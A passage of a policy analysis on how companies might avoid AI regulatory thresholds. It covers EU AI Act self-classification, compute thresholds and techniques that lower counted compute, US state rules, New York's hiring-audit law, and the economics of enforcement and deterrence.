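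Providers can still argue about whether a failure would endanger anyone. For example, a company might sell software that predicts wear in a lift's brakes as a way to cut maintenance costs. It can say that missing a worn brake endangers nobody, because the regular inspection will find it and the lift has a backup brake. But building owners may buy the software so that they can inspect less often, and then a missed brake is dangerous. The provider has to judge the danger before the sale, and it has an interest in assuming that every other precaution will stay in place.

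The drafting may also leave a gap for property. The definition refers to the health and safety of "persons or property", while paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. A part used solely for performance optimisation, whose failure could burn down an empty warehouse, arguably leaves the high-risk tier under paragraph 1a and is not returned to it by paragraph 1b. Legislators may not have intended this, since the recital also refers to harm to property.

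### Calling the tool advisory

Many vendors describe their software as decision support and stress that a person has the final say. According to paragraph 70 of the European Commission's draft, this human involvement has no effect on whether a use is listed as high-risk, because the intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant". A tool that recommends which benefits claims to refuse is for assessing benefits claims, even if a person makes the final decision. Otherwise, a provider could escape the high-risk duties by complying with one of them, human oversight.

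Paragraph 71 gives human involvement a smaller role, as evidence that the system meets one of the conditions of the Article 6(3) exemption. It supports the exemption if an official finishes a decision before the software checks it, but not if the official only approves what the software proposed.

This rule is blunt because it puts the tool in the same tier however carefully people review its output. A caseworker who spends an hour on each file and consults the tool at the end is a much better safeguard than a clerk who approves 300 recommendations a day. But the provider classifies its product before it knows which kind of office will buy it, and it can easily promise careful review. The oversight duty, which applies once the system is in the tier, is a better way to address the quality of the review.

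### Tests of how much the output matters

American states have chosen tests in which human review can affect whether the law covers a tool. Colorado's law applies when a tool's output materially influences a consequential decision. This means the output must be more than a de minimis (negligible) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. The law also excludes tools that people use "solely" to summarise, organise or present information for human review.

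An employer cannot escape the test by renaming the tool, because the test depends on what happened in the decision. The employer can still argue about how much the tool mattered. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for deciding this. Under the first, a factor is negligible only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it does not become negligible just because other factors weighed more. Under the second, a factor is negligible if it is not substantial, which may be the case when independent information played a significantly larger role.

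Under both standards, Colorado would presume material influence if the output is about the individual, the decision is consistent with it, and the decision-maker reviewed it or it screened what they saw. Under the first standard, a company could rebut this presumption by showing that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output, never saw it, or applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade average. Under the second, the company could show that someone with the necessary knowledge and authority independently reviewed substantial other information, and that this information supported the outcome.

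Suppose software gives an applicant 62 out of 100. A trained recruiter who is free to decide either way sees the score, reads the whole CV and rejects the applicant. California's regulations, included in the table, also apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making.

| Rule | What it asks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
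| EU AI Act, Annex III | Did the provider intend the tool to evaluate candidates? | High-risk |
| Colorado, first proposed standard | Did the score have more than a trivial impact? | Covered, because the recruiter recorded no view before seeing the score |
| Colorado, second proposed standard | Was the score a substantial factor? | Probably not covered, if the CV also supports a rejection |
| California | Did someone who understood the score analyse it with other information, and have the power to change the result? | Not covered |

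Colorado's first standard rewards a change that lowers risk. A recruiter who writes down a judgement before looking at the score cannot have based that judgement on it. A company could still abuse this by having recruiters enter a provisional "no" for everybody, so the record would need to include reasons. The second standard is easier to satisfy on paper. Most CVs contain something that would support either decision, and a company can establish authority and expertise through job descriptions and training records. None of this shows that the decision would have been the same without the score.

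Colorado seems to be heading for the second standard. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports that the state's interim draft of 6 October adopted it and kept the presumption. The Chamber wants the state to drop the condition about consistency with the outcome because, it says, the condition confuses correlation with causation. A skilled reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption every time. That is a fair point about what agreement can prove, but the company holds the evidence of how its staff reached their decisions and the applicant has none, so it makes sense to ask the company to produce it.

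Other trade groups want more. CCIA, which represents technology companies, asked in *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) for a presumption that the law does not cover general-purpose tools where a human retains full authority over the decision, "even if the output is referenced in the process." This would bring back the advisory label in its simplest form, since nearly every employer can say that its recruiters have full authority. In *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules September 3 2026* (2026), SIFMA, which represents the securities industry, supported the second standard with changes and asked the state to accept that "automated out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision.

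The stakes are lower than in the EU, because Colorado's duties are mainly to give notices, explanations and a chance to correct data or obtain human review. These duties still matter to a rejected applicant, because a company that rebuts the presumption need not tell the applicant that a score existed. The state must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page.

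The draft rules also limit the exclusion for summaries. They define an inference as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" that the tool reaches. A summary that only restates a nurse's CV would qualify for the exclusion, but one that adds "changes jobs often" might not.

### The federal test and its inventories

The US government applies a test of this type to its own agencies. Memo M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, treats an AI use as high-impact when the output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. This test appears harder to meet than Colorado's, since an output can have a real influence on a decision without being a principal basis for it. But a use can be high-impact even with human oversight. The memo presumes that certain listed uses are high-impact, though an agency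 can determine that a particular system does not meet the definition. Agencies have a reason to do so, because high-impact uses require testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continued monitoring.

Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, which can record these determinations as a separate category. A count of them would show how often each agency departs from the presumption, but not whether it was right to do so. A high count might mean that officials are avoiding work, or that the list covers too many harmless tools. More telling evidence would be two agencies classifying the same product differently, or an unchanged system leaving the high-impact category from one year to the next.

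Even such a limited count will not be available for most relabelling in the EU, because Article 6 does not require a provider to register a product it has described so that it matches nothing on the list of high-risk uses.

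## Keeping a model under a compute or company-size threshold

Relabelling a model cannot bring it below a compute threshold, because the amount of computation used to train it stays the same. To stay below the threshold, a developer has to train with less computation or arrange the training so that part of it does not count. Some American laws also set a company-size threshold, which a developer might try to avoid by putting the model in a smaller company.

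### What a compute threshold measures

Developers train a language model by feeding it text in small pieces called tokens and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. For the most common design, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training it on another two trillion tokens would put it over the threshold.

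Lawmakers use this number partly because a large training run takes considerable planning, so the developer can estimate the total before it starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single figure. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, though the Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy". An early estimate lets a developer warn the regulator before the model exists, but it also lets the developer plan to stop just short of the threshold.

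Providers may measure training compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30%, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total is 1.04 × 10^25. That tolerance is sensible for a forecast but harder to defend for a finished run that ended close to the threshold, when the provider has its own hardware records.

### The current thresholds

The EU's stricter tier for models above 10^25 FLOP addresses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. A provider in this tier must evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition period for older models, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Unlike the high-risk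 rules, this threshold therefore already gives companies duties to avoid. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical talks with companies.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures and will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's law.

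Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run in its published findings, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the EU threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and its priorities for 2026 included a review, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

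### Four ways to gain capability without counted compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that could make a model more capable without a matching increase in the compute that counts toward a legal threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote it while President Biden's Executive Order 14110 still required reports on models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so their proposals for it now matter mainly as templates for other laws.

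The first technique is fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest amount of fine-tuning that would measurably improve a model's general ability. They used a formula from the 2022 *Chinchilla* study that relates compute to test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A 2% fall in loss is large enough to distinguish from chance, which takes 14.4% more compute according to the formula. They rounded this up and proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one run or in total.

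This floor would spare the thousands of people who make small changes to existing models. But it assumes that fine-tuning improves a model at the same rate as more of the original training. That assumption is often wrong. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

The second technique is to reuse an existing model. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Two related methods, kickstarting and reincarnation, use trained agents to speed up the training of new ones. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. They suggest lowering the threshold by the same factor for models made this way, which would make it 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

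Tenfold is a generous estimate for distillation. Some of the examples, such as Orca, a 2023 model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and shrunken versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, show only that the student was smaller than its teacher, not that it performed as well. In the one comparison plotted at equal performance, distillation saved 60% of the compute, a factor of 2.5. The tenfold figure has better support for kickstarting and reincarnation, but those experiments used reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, not general-purpose language models.

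Model expansion adds new parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger version, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. This saves an estimated 20% to 76% of training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or more cautiously to 2 × 10^24. The 76% figure comes from an image model. The same method saved 39% on a small version of BERT and 60% on a small GPT model, but savings on models this small may not carry over to models thousands of times larger.

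The last technique moves compute from training to inference, when the finished model answers requests. A model can write many answers and pick the best, or reason for longer before it replies. According to estimates used by Pistillo and Villalobos, spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times the usual compute per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

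They propose adding the equivalent training compute to the model's total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 per request. If its developer let it use 10^14, a thousand times more, the law would treat it as a 10^26 model. (Their own example uses 10^15 and calls that a rise of three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

A threshold that counted the compute used to answer requests would be very difficult to enforce. Customers often choose how long a model works on a request, so the same model could change tiers from one request to the next. Relying on heavy inference is also an expensive way to avoid a rule about training, because the cost recurs with every request. Lawmakers would do better to test what the model can do at the highest setting its provider offers.

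### Counting one model several ways

Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It later trains the model on newer text, using 1.5 × 10^24, and then on mathematics and coding problems, using another 1 × 10^24. The table shows how the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would apply under different counting rules.

| Counting rule | Compute counted, in units of 10^24 FLOP | Above the threshold? |
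|---|---|---|
| Each run separately | 8, 1.5 and 1 | No |
| All runs by one provider | 10.5 | Yes |
| Later runs by an independent second company | 2.5, or 31% of the base model | Probably not |
| The same, but the second company uses 3 instead of 2.5 | 11, including the base model | Probably |

The EU counts a model's training compute cumulatively. The Act's preamble includes fine-tuning in the total, and the European Commission treats everything a provider does after the first large training run as development of the same model, even after release. Like the combined-system rule for high-risk systems, this prevents a provider from avoiding the rules by dividing the work. A provider that starts below the threshold must monitor its total and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold.

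Under the 15% rule that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for the United States, the example would also be above the threshold. The last run is only 12.5% of the original training, but the two later runs together come to 31%. The EU doesn't need such a minimum for a provider's own work, because it already counts every run.

California's SB 53 closes a gap in SB 1047, the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 counted large amounts of fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations, so a developer could have stopped the original training run just below that threshold and then fine-tuned the model past it. SB 53 counts the original run together with any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer adds.

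### When another company does the later training

Cumulative counting works well when one company does all the training. For a company that modifies someone else's model, the EU uses a different rule. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as a sign of such a change.

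The table's third row shows the gap. A third of the base model's compute is about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a second company that uses 2.5 × 10^24 probably does not become a provider. The first company is responsible for a model below the threshold, and nobody has to notify the Commission about the modified model, even though training it took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total. If the second company uses 3 × 10^24, it becomes a provider and apparently must count the compute used to train the weights (the trained parameters) it reused, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25.

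Two companies could arrange this on purpose. The Commission treats training done on the original provider's behalf as the provider's own, which clearly covers a contractor. But a sister company with its own product and customers could argue that it acts for itself, and the Commission would have to decide case by case, partly by looking at who controls the weights.

The arrangement also depends on the second company being able to find out or estimate the base model's compute. If it cannot, and the base model is outside the systemic-risk tier, the threshold drops to a third of the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to indicate that a model is general-purpose. The second company's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be 75 times that threshold, so the company would become a provider.

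The one-third rule is very loose for the largest models. If a model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a third is about 1.7 × 10^26, so a company could use 16 times the EU threshold to modify it without reaching the line. The Commission uses a proportion because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger. That is true, but a modification that uses 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP is hardly minor. The Commission could still find the change significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative. It could also add a fixed upper limit, so that any modification above 10^25 FLOP made the modifier a provider.

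Another option is to compare how the model behaves before and after the change. A series of expert reports listed by the European Commission (2025) includes a framework for doing this. Behavioural tests would catch a modification that uses little compute but has a large effect, which a compute rule misses, but they would take more work and leave more room for dispute.

### Distillation from a larger model

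Pistillo and Villalobos wrote that the AI Act did not address reuse of a model. The European Commission has since filled part of this gap in its guidelines, mostly in developers' favour. The compute used to train existing models counts towards the threshold if a developer merges those models or starts from their weights, but the compute used to train a teacher model does not count when a student model learns from its outputs.

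Compute used to run the teacher model counts toward the student's total if the teacher generates training data that is not publicly accessible. The provider must include discarded data, so if it generates 100 examples and keeps ten, it counts the compute for all 100. Generating the data usually takes much less compute than training the teacher did, so the student of a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP can remain well below 10^25 FLOP.

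There are good reasons not to count all of a teacher's training. The teacher may belong to another company that keeps its figures secret, and a small translation model for phones does not become dangerous because it learned from a large one. Both reasons are much weaker when one company trains both models and the student is nearly as capable as its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering every student whose teacher is above the threshold, which would include the translation model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was narrower, covering a model distilled from a frontier model only if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million.

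A company might also keep the teacher in-house and sell only the student. This may not work in the EU, because the Commission considers a model on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service it supplies to others. Training the student could arguably be such a process. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act excludes unreleased models. Even if the Act covers the teacher, the student would not automatically fall into the same higher tier.

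### Revenue thresholds and affiliates

A developer is unlikely to turn away customers just to stay below $500 million in revenue. It is more likely to develop the model through a separate company with little revenue of its own. California's definition prevents the simplest version of this by adding together the revenue of all companies under common control, so a research subsidiary of a large technology group counts as a large developer even if it earns little itself.

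Because control is narrower than financial support, a small developer could get most of its money and computing power from a much larger company that holds a minority stake, and their revenues might still count separately. The EU's general definition of small and medium-sized companies, which matters for some of the AI Act's lighter duties, also counts part of the revenue and staff of companies linked by a stake of 25% or more. In July 2026, the EU extended some of those lighter duties to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps, as Mayer Brown explains.

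SB 53's compute test appears to have a gap, because the law counts affiliates together only for revenue. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a sister company continues the training with another 4 × 10^25. The model is over the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has used that many operations itself. California's attorney general could argue that whoever directed the plan "initiated" the training, a word in the law's definition of a developer. An express rule on affiliates' compute would be safer.

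### Designation by capability

The European Commission can also place a model in the higher tier, whatever its compute, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. This power is the best available response to distillation and heavy inference because it applies however the developer achieved the result.

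It has two limits. First, the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, whereas a provider that crosses the compute threshold has them immediately, even if it doesn't notify the Commission. A developer that stays below the threshold gains at least the time the Commission needs to investigate. Second, the standard rises as the field advances, so a distilled model that would have been among the best in the world two years ago may no longer qualify.

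The moving standard also lets providers above the compute threshold lawfully seek an exemption. They can notify the Commission and argue that their model is well behind the most advanced ones despite its compute. They have to supply the evidence, and pointing to safeguards is not enough. A developer with a mediocre model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might find this easier than redesigning its training to use a sixth less compute.

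According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an early draft of SB 1047 covered models that could reasonably be expected to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This test would still have covered equally capable models as training became more efficient, but developers would have had to predict benchmark results before they knew whether the law applied.

### Whether models cluster below the line

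If developers were avoiding the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, many models would fall just below it and few just above, a pattern economists call bunching. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it estimates reached the threshold, and another 22 that probably did not but could have. Six of the 33 have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so there was no obvious gap just above the threshold.

That is little evidence about avoidance, because the list runs only to about mid-2025, before the EU duties began. It is more useful as a baseline for later comparison. Epoch AI also built the list by searching for models above the threshold, so its count of models just below is incomplete.

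In any case, the estimates are too rough to show whether a group of developers stopped just below the threshold, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP for example. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. When it tested this method on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, a model known to have used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, it got 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. For Inflection-2.5, the developer's statements implied about 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch AI entered 1.0 × 10^25 because the model outperformed a predecessor that had used that much.

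Better data would not establish motive either, because developers have strong commercial reasons to train smaller models, which cost less to make and much less to run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10^25 FLOP. But OpenAI was also selling larger models above that threshold, so keeping the small ones below it would not have freed the company from the systemic-risk duties. Lower running costs are a much more likely explanation for their size.

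Avoidance would be more plausible if a developer's best model were just below the threshold and it had no model above it. It would be more suspicious still if the developer had no technical or financial reason for cutting short a planned training run or handing the last part of it to a related company. Providers' compute records would help to show this. The Commission expects providers to document their estimates and assumptions, but those below the threshold do not have to notify it.

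## How wrong self-classification is found and penalised

No authority approves an exemption under Article 6(3) of the AI Act in advance, so someone has to notice afterwards if the provider has misclassified its system. The main clues are the provider's written assessment and its entry in an EU database, both of which Article 6(4) requires.

### The written assessment

Under paragraph 115 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, the provider should describe the system's intended purpose in its assessment, explain why the system falls within a listed use, name the condition it relies on, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The maker of a CV parser, for example, would write that the parser is for recruitment, that it performs a narrow procedural task, and that copying dates into a database does not evaluate anyone.

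The explanation of why the system is on the high-risk list is probably the most useful part for an authority, because a provider that has conceded in writing that its system is listed will struggle to deny it later. But a provider with a weak case can avoid this by claiming from the start that the list doesn't cover its product.

The draft has no explicit question about which other products the system connects to, although those connections can decide the classification under the combined-system rule. An assessment of the parser could therefore be accurate in every line but still give the wrong classification, because it omits the ranker that uses the parser's data.

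### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to abolish the registration requirement for exempted systems but keep the written assessment. The stated aim was to reduce the burden on providers whose systems do only narrow or preparatory tasks. The Commission estimated that the whole package of amendments, which includes this change, would save €297 million to €433 million.

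The EU's data protection bodies objected in January. The EDPB, the board of national data protection authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, supported the general aim of cutting paperwork but warned of "an undesirable incentive for providers to unduly claim exemptions to avoid public scrutiny" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they also argued that customers would find it harder to check what they were buying.

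According to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 that kept registration. Recital 22 of the final law calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but says its content should be simpler. Parliament and the Council therefore deleted two items from the form: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, and the list of member states where the provider sells the system.

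Deleting the summary probably saves providers very little work, since they still have to write the full assessment it would have been drawn from. Outsiders lose more, because they can see that a provider relies on the "preparatory task" condition but not why it thinks that condition fits. The summary might have been bland, but outsiders could still have checked it for contradictions with the provider's sales page.

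The table shows what remains visible for most exempted systems.

| Information | Public database | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, product name and intended purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Condition relied on | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the product is still on the market | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for the exemption, including why there is no profiling | No | On request |
| Countries where the provider sells it | No | Must ask or investigate |
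| Other products it works with | Not required | Must ask or investigate |

The database must be machine-readable, so a researcher could count exemptions by condition or look for a provider that has registered several adjoining hiring modules. An authority could then investigate whether that provider had split up a single system, though the registrations alone would not prove it.

Providers register police, migration and border systems in a restricted section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the restricted entry for an exempted system does not include the condition the provider relied on for the exemption. An authority with access to the entry would still have to ask for the provider's assessment to find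 out.

### How an authority finds and corrects a mistake

Article 80 lets a market surveillance authority evaluate an exempted system when it has "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk. That reason could come from the database, a complaint or a whistleblower. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, but a rejected job applicant will rarely have much evidence. The Act's right to an explanation of a decision covers only high-risk systems, so a wrong exemption removes one way an applicant might discover the mistake. Providers of exempted systems also do not have to report serious incidents.

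The authority has better tools. It can demand the written assessment, and general EU product law lets it buy samples under a cover identity and take them apart. For hiring software, an official could pose as a customer and watch a demonstration. That might reveal more than the assessment, especially if the sales staff show a product labelled as a document organiser ranking candidates.

Article 80 requires the authority to judge the classification by the conditions in Article 6(3) "and the Commission guidelines", which gives the guidelines more practical weight than their non-binding status suggests.

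If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to bring it into compliance and set a deadline. The provider has to correct every affected system it has sold anywhere in the EU. If the provider does not take adequate corrective action, the authority must restrict or prohibit sales, or withdraw or recall the product. Other national authorities and the Commission then have three months to object to the measure.

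Article 80 provides for fines when the provider misses the deadline for compliance, or when the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. The second ground depends on purpose, so the authority needs evidence of why the provider chose the classification. An internal message proposing to rename a scoring feature would be good evidence of intent to circumvent, while a legal memo that reached a wrong but defensible conclusion would suggest an honest mistake.

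The Act is less clear on whether a provider can also be fined for a careless mistake that it corrected on time. Article 80 suggests that it can't. But a wrongly exempted system was high-risk all along, so its provider was breaching the ordinary duties of a high-risk provider, and Article 99 allows fines for those breaches. Article 99 also lists negligence as a factor in setting fines, which would make little sense if only deliberate breaches could be fined.

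The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, and the July 2026 amendments extended this rule to small mid-caps. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Failing to document or register an exemption is not on Article 99's list of breaches that carry the 3% maximum, so the penalty depends largely on national law.

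It is harder for authorities to act against a relabelled product. Article 80 covers systems that the provider exempted under Article 6(3), not those it says were never on the high-risk list. An authority could use Article 79 if the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or Article 83 if paperwork is missing. In either case, it would have to find a product that has no entry in the database.

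### Which authority is responsible

National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, but the July amendments gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for two groups. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same undertaking. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

The AI Office would supervise a model developer that sells its own CV-ranking tool, and LinkedIn for a ranking tool built into its platform. A national authority would supervise a start-up that builds a similar tool on a licensed model. National authorities would also supervise ordinary employers that use any of these tools, because the AI Office supervises deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider.

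The AI Office's oversight of a developer's own systems has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also oversee systems provided by police and border authorities, and systems that financial institutions provide in direct connection with their financial services, so a bank's financial supervisor still oversees a credit-scoring system the bank builds itself.

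The "same undertaking" wording prevents a developer from choosing its supervisor by moving the hiring tool to a sister company. Similar products could still face different outcomes depending on whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises them. The European Parliament and Council let the AI Office fine a breach of any applicable provision, including those not listed in Article 99. It could therefore fine a model developer for failing to register an exemption, even where a national authority might lack a comparable power. The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company fails to comply with an order.

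The AI Office must publish its non-compliance decisions and name the companies. It can also close a case by making a company's promises binding. It publishes those decisions too, but they may not settle whether the original classification was wrong. A national authority that suspects a system in the AI Office's area can ask the Office to act, but may wait up to four months to hear whether it will. The European Commission estimated in its 2025 proposal that the new work, including a test environment for companies, would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of them redeployed from existing posts.

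The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so the EU has no record of wrong exemptions, corrections or fines. The closest case with data is a city law on hiring software.

### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated employment decision tools. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making.

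The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means, including human judgement. If a recruiter gives a software score 40% of the weight and a reading of the CV 60%, the tool is outside the law unless the recruiter also lets the score overrule other conclusions. The score may still decide hundreds of cases. The employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and does not have to file that decision anywhere.

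In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents a job applicant should be able to find under the law. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have given the tools' output too little weight to be covered. Some were probably covered and ignored the law, and the students may have missed documents that were hard to find. All of these leave the same empty result, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", so the count cannot show how many employers evaded the law.

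Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often, and 0.8 is a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The results might mean that the tools were fair, but an employer that received a bad result could also stop using the tool, or decide that the law did not cover it, and publish nothing. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain the pattern.

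A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

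The gap between one and 17 is good evidence that the department's checks were weak. It does not give a rate of evasion, because the 17 were potential breaches. Establishing a breach may require knowing how much weight an employer gave the software, which is information that the company holds.

EU registration would remove part of this uncertainty, because a provider that claims the exemption must appear in the database. An employer in New York that decides it is outside the law leaves no such record. The Commission's proposal, which did not pass, would have made exempted systems as hard to count as New York's missing audits. It will still be hard to count systems that providers say were never on the high-risk list.

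### When misclassification pays

A provider that cares only about money will compare what it saves by misclassifying a system with the fine it expects to pay. On this simple view, if the high-risk duties would cost €200,000 a year, misclassification saves money when the yearly chance of a fine times its size is below €200,000. The table uses the maximum fines and assumes that each company's staff numbers match its size class.

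| Worldwide turnover | Size class | Maximum fine | Yearly chance of a fine needed to cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 million | Small or medium-sized | €150,000 | Not possible |
| €40 million | Small or medium-sized | €1.2 million | 17% |
| €100 million | Small mid-cap | €3 million | 7% |
| €1 billion | Large | €30 million | 0.7% |

For the smallest company, even a fine that was certain to be imposed would be less than one year's saving. If an authority took three years to find the system, the company would have saved €600,000 and could be fined at most a quarter of that. Authorities are supposed to consider the financial benefit of a breach when they set a fine, but they cannot exceed the maximum.

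The chance of a fine is also lower than the chance of detection if the authority has to prove that a company misclassified its system to avoid the rules. If the authority finds 20% of misclassified systems each year and can prove this purpose in a quarter of those cases, the yearly chance of a fine is 5%, enough to deter the €1 billion company but not the other three. These numbers are illustrative, and actual fines would often be well below the maximum, which would weaken deterrence further.

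Providers that misclassify a system also risk losing sales, and for small providers this threat probably matters more than the fine. A small company whose main product is a hiring tool could lose most of its revenue if an authority withdrew the tool from the market. Customers may also leave a supplier whose classification was found to be wrong. The European Commission's draft encourages deployers to check the database before they buy. A large employer that also asked to see the assessment could spot a poorly supported exemption without any action by an authority.

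New York's experience suggests that the main problem may be the low chance of being penalised rather than the size of the penalty. A first violation there costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use without a valid audit counts as a separate violation. A year of daily use could cost an employer about $546,000, before any penalties for missing notices. If an audit cost $20,000, a yearly chance of about 4% of paying that maximum would make the audit worthwhile. But there were only two complaints, and the department found one problem among 32 companies, so an employer had little reason to expect even a 4% chance.

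## What happens when firms face a regulatory threshold

A company that lawfully gets below a regulatory threshold avoids the risk of being caught misclassifying its system, but it has to give something up, such as sales, a useful feature or the convenience of running one business instead of two. Economists have studied this choice at thresholds set by tax, pollution, labour and securities laws. Some firms shrink, and others split, start small or change how the law counts them.

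### When firms shrink, split or comply

Suppose a rule costs every firm above a certain size a fixed amount, F, each year. A firm whose most profitable size is above the threshold can comply and pay F, or stay below the threshold and give up some profit. It will stay below if the profit it gives up is smaller than F. Firms that would otherwise be just over the threshold therefore stay below it, because they give up very little, while firms that would be far above it comply because they would lose too much by shrinking.

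A firm can also divide into n parts, each small enough to escape the rule. If each extra part costs s a year in separate accounts, contracts and management, dividing saves money when (n − 1)s is less than F. Larger firms need more parts, so a firm three times the size of the threshold needs at least three.

In the table, the rule applies above a size of 100 and costs €200,000 a year. Each extra part costs €60,000, and a firm loses €2,000 in profit for each unit of size it gives up.

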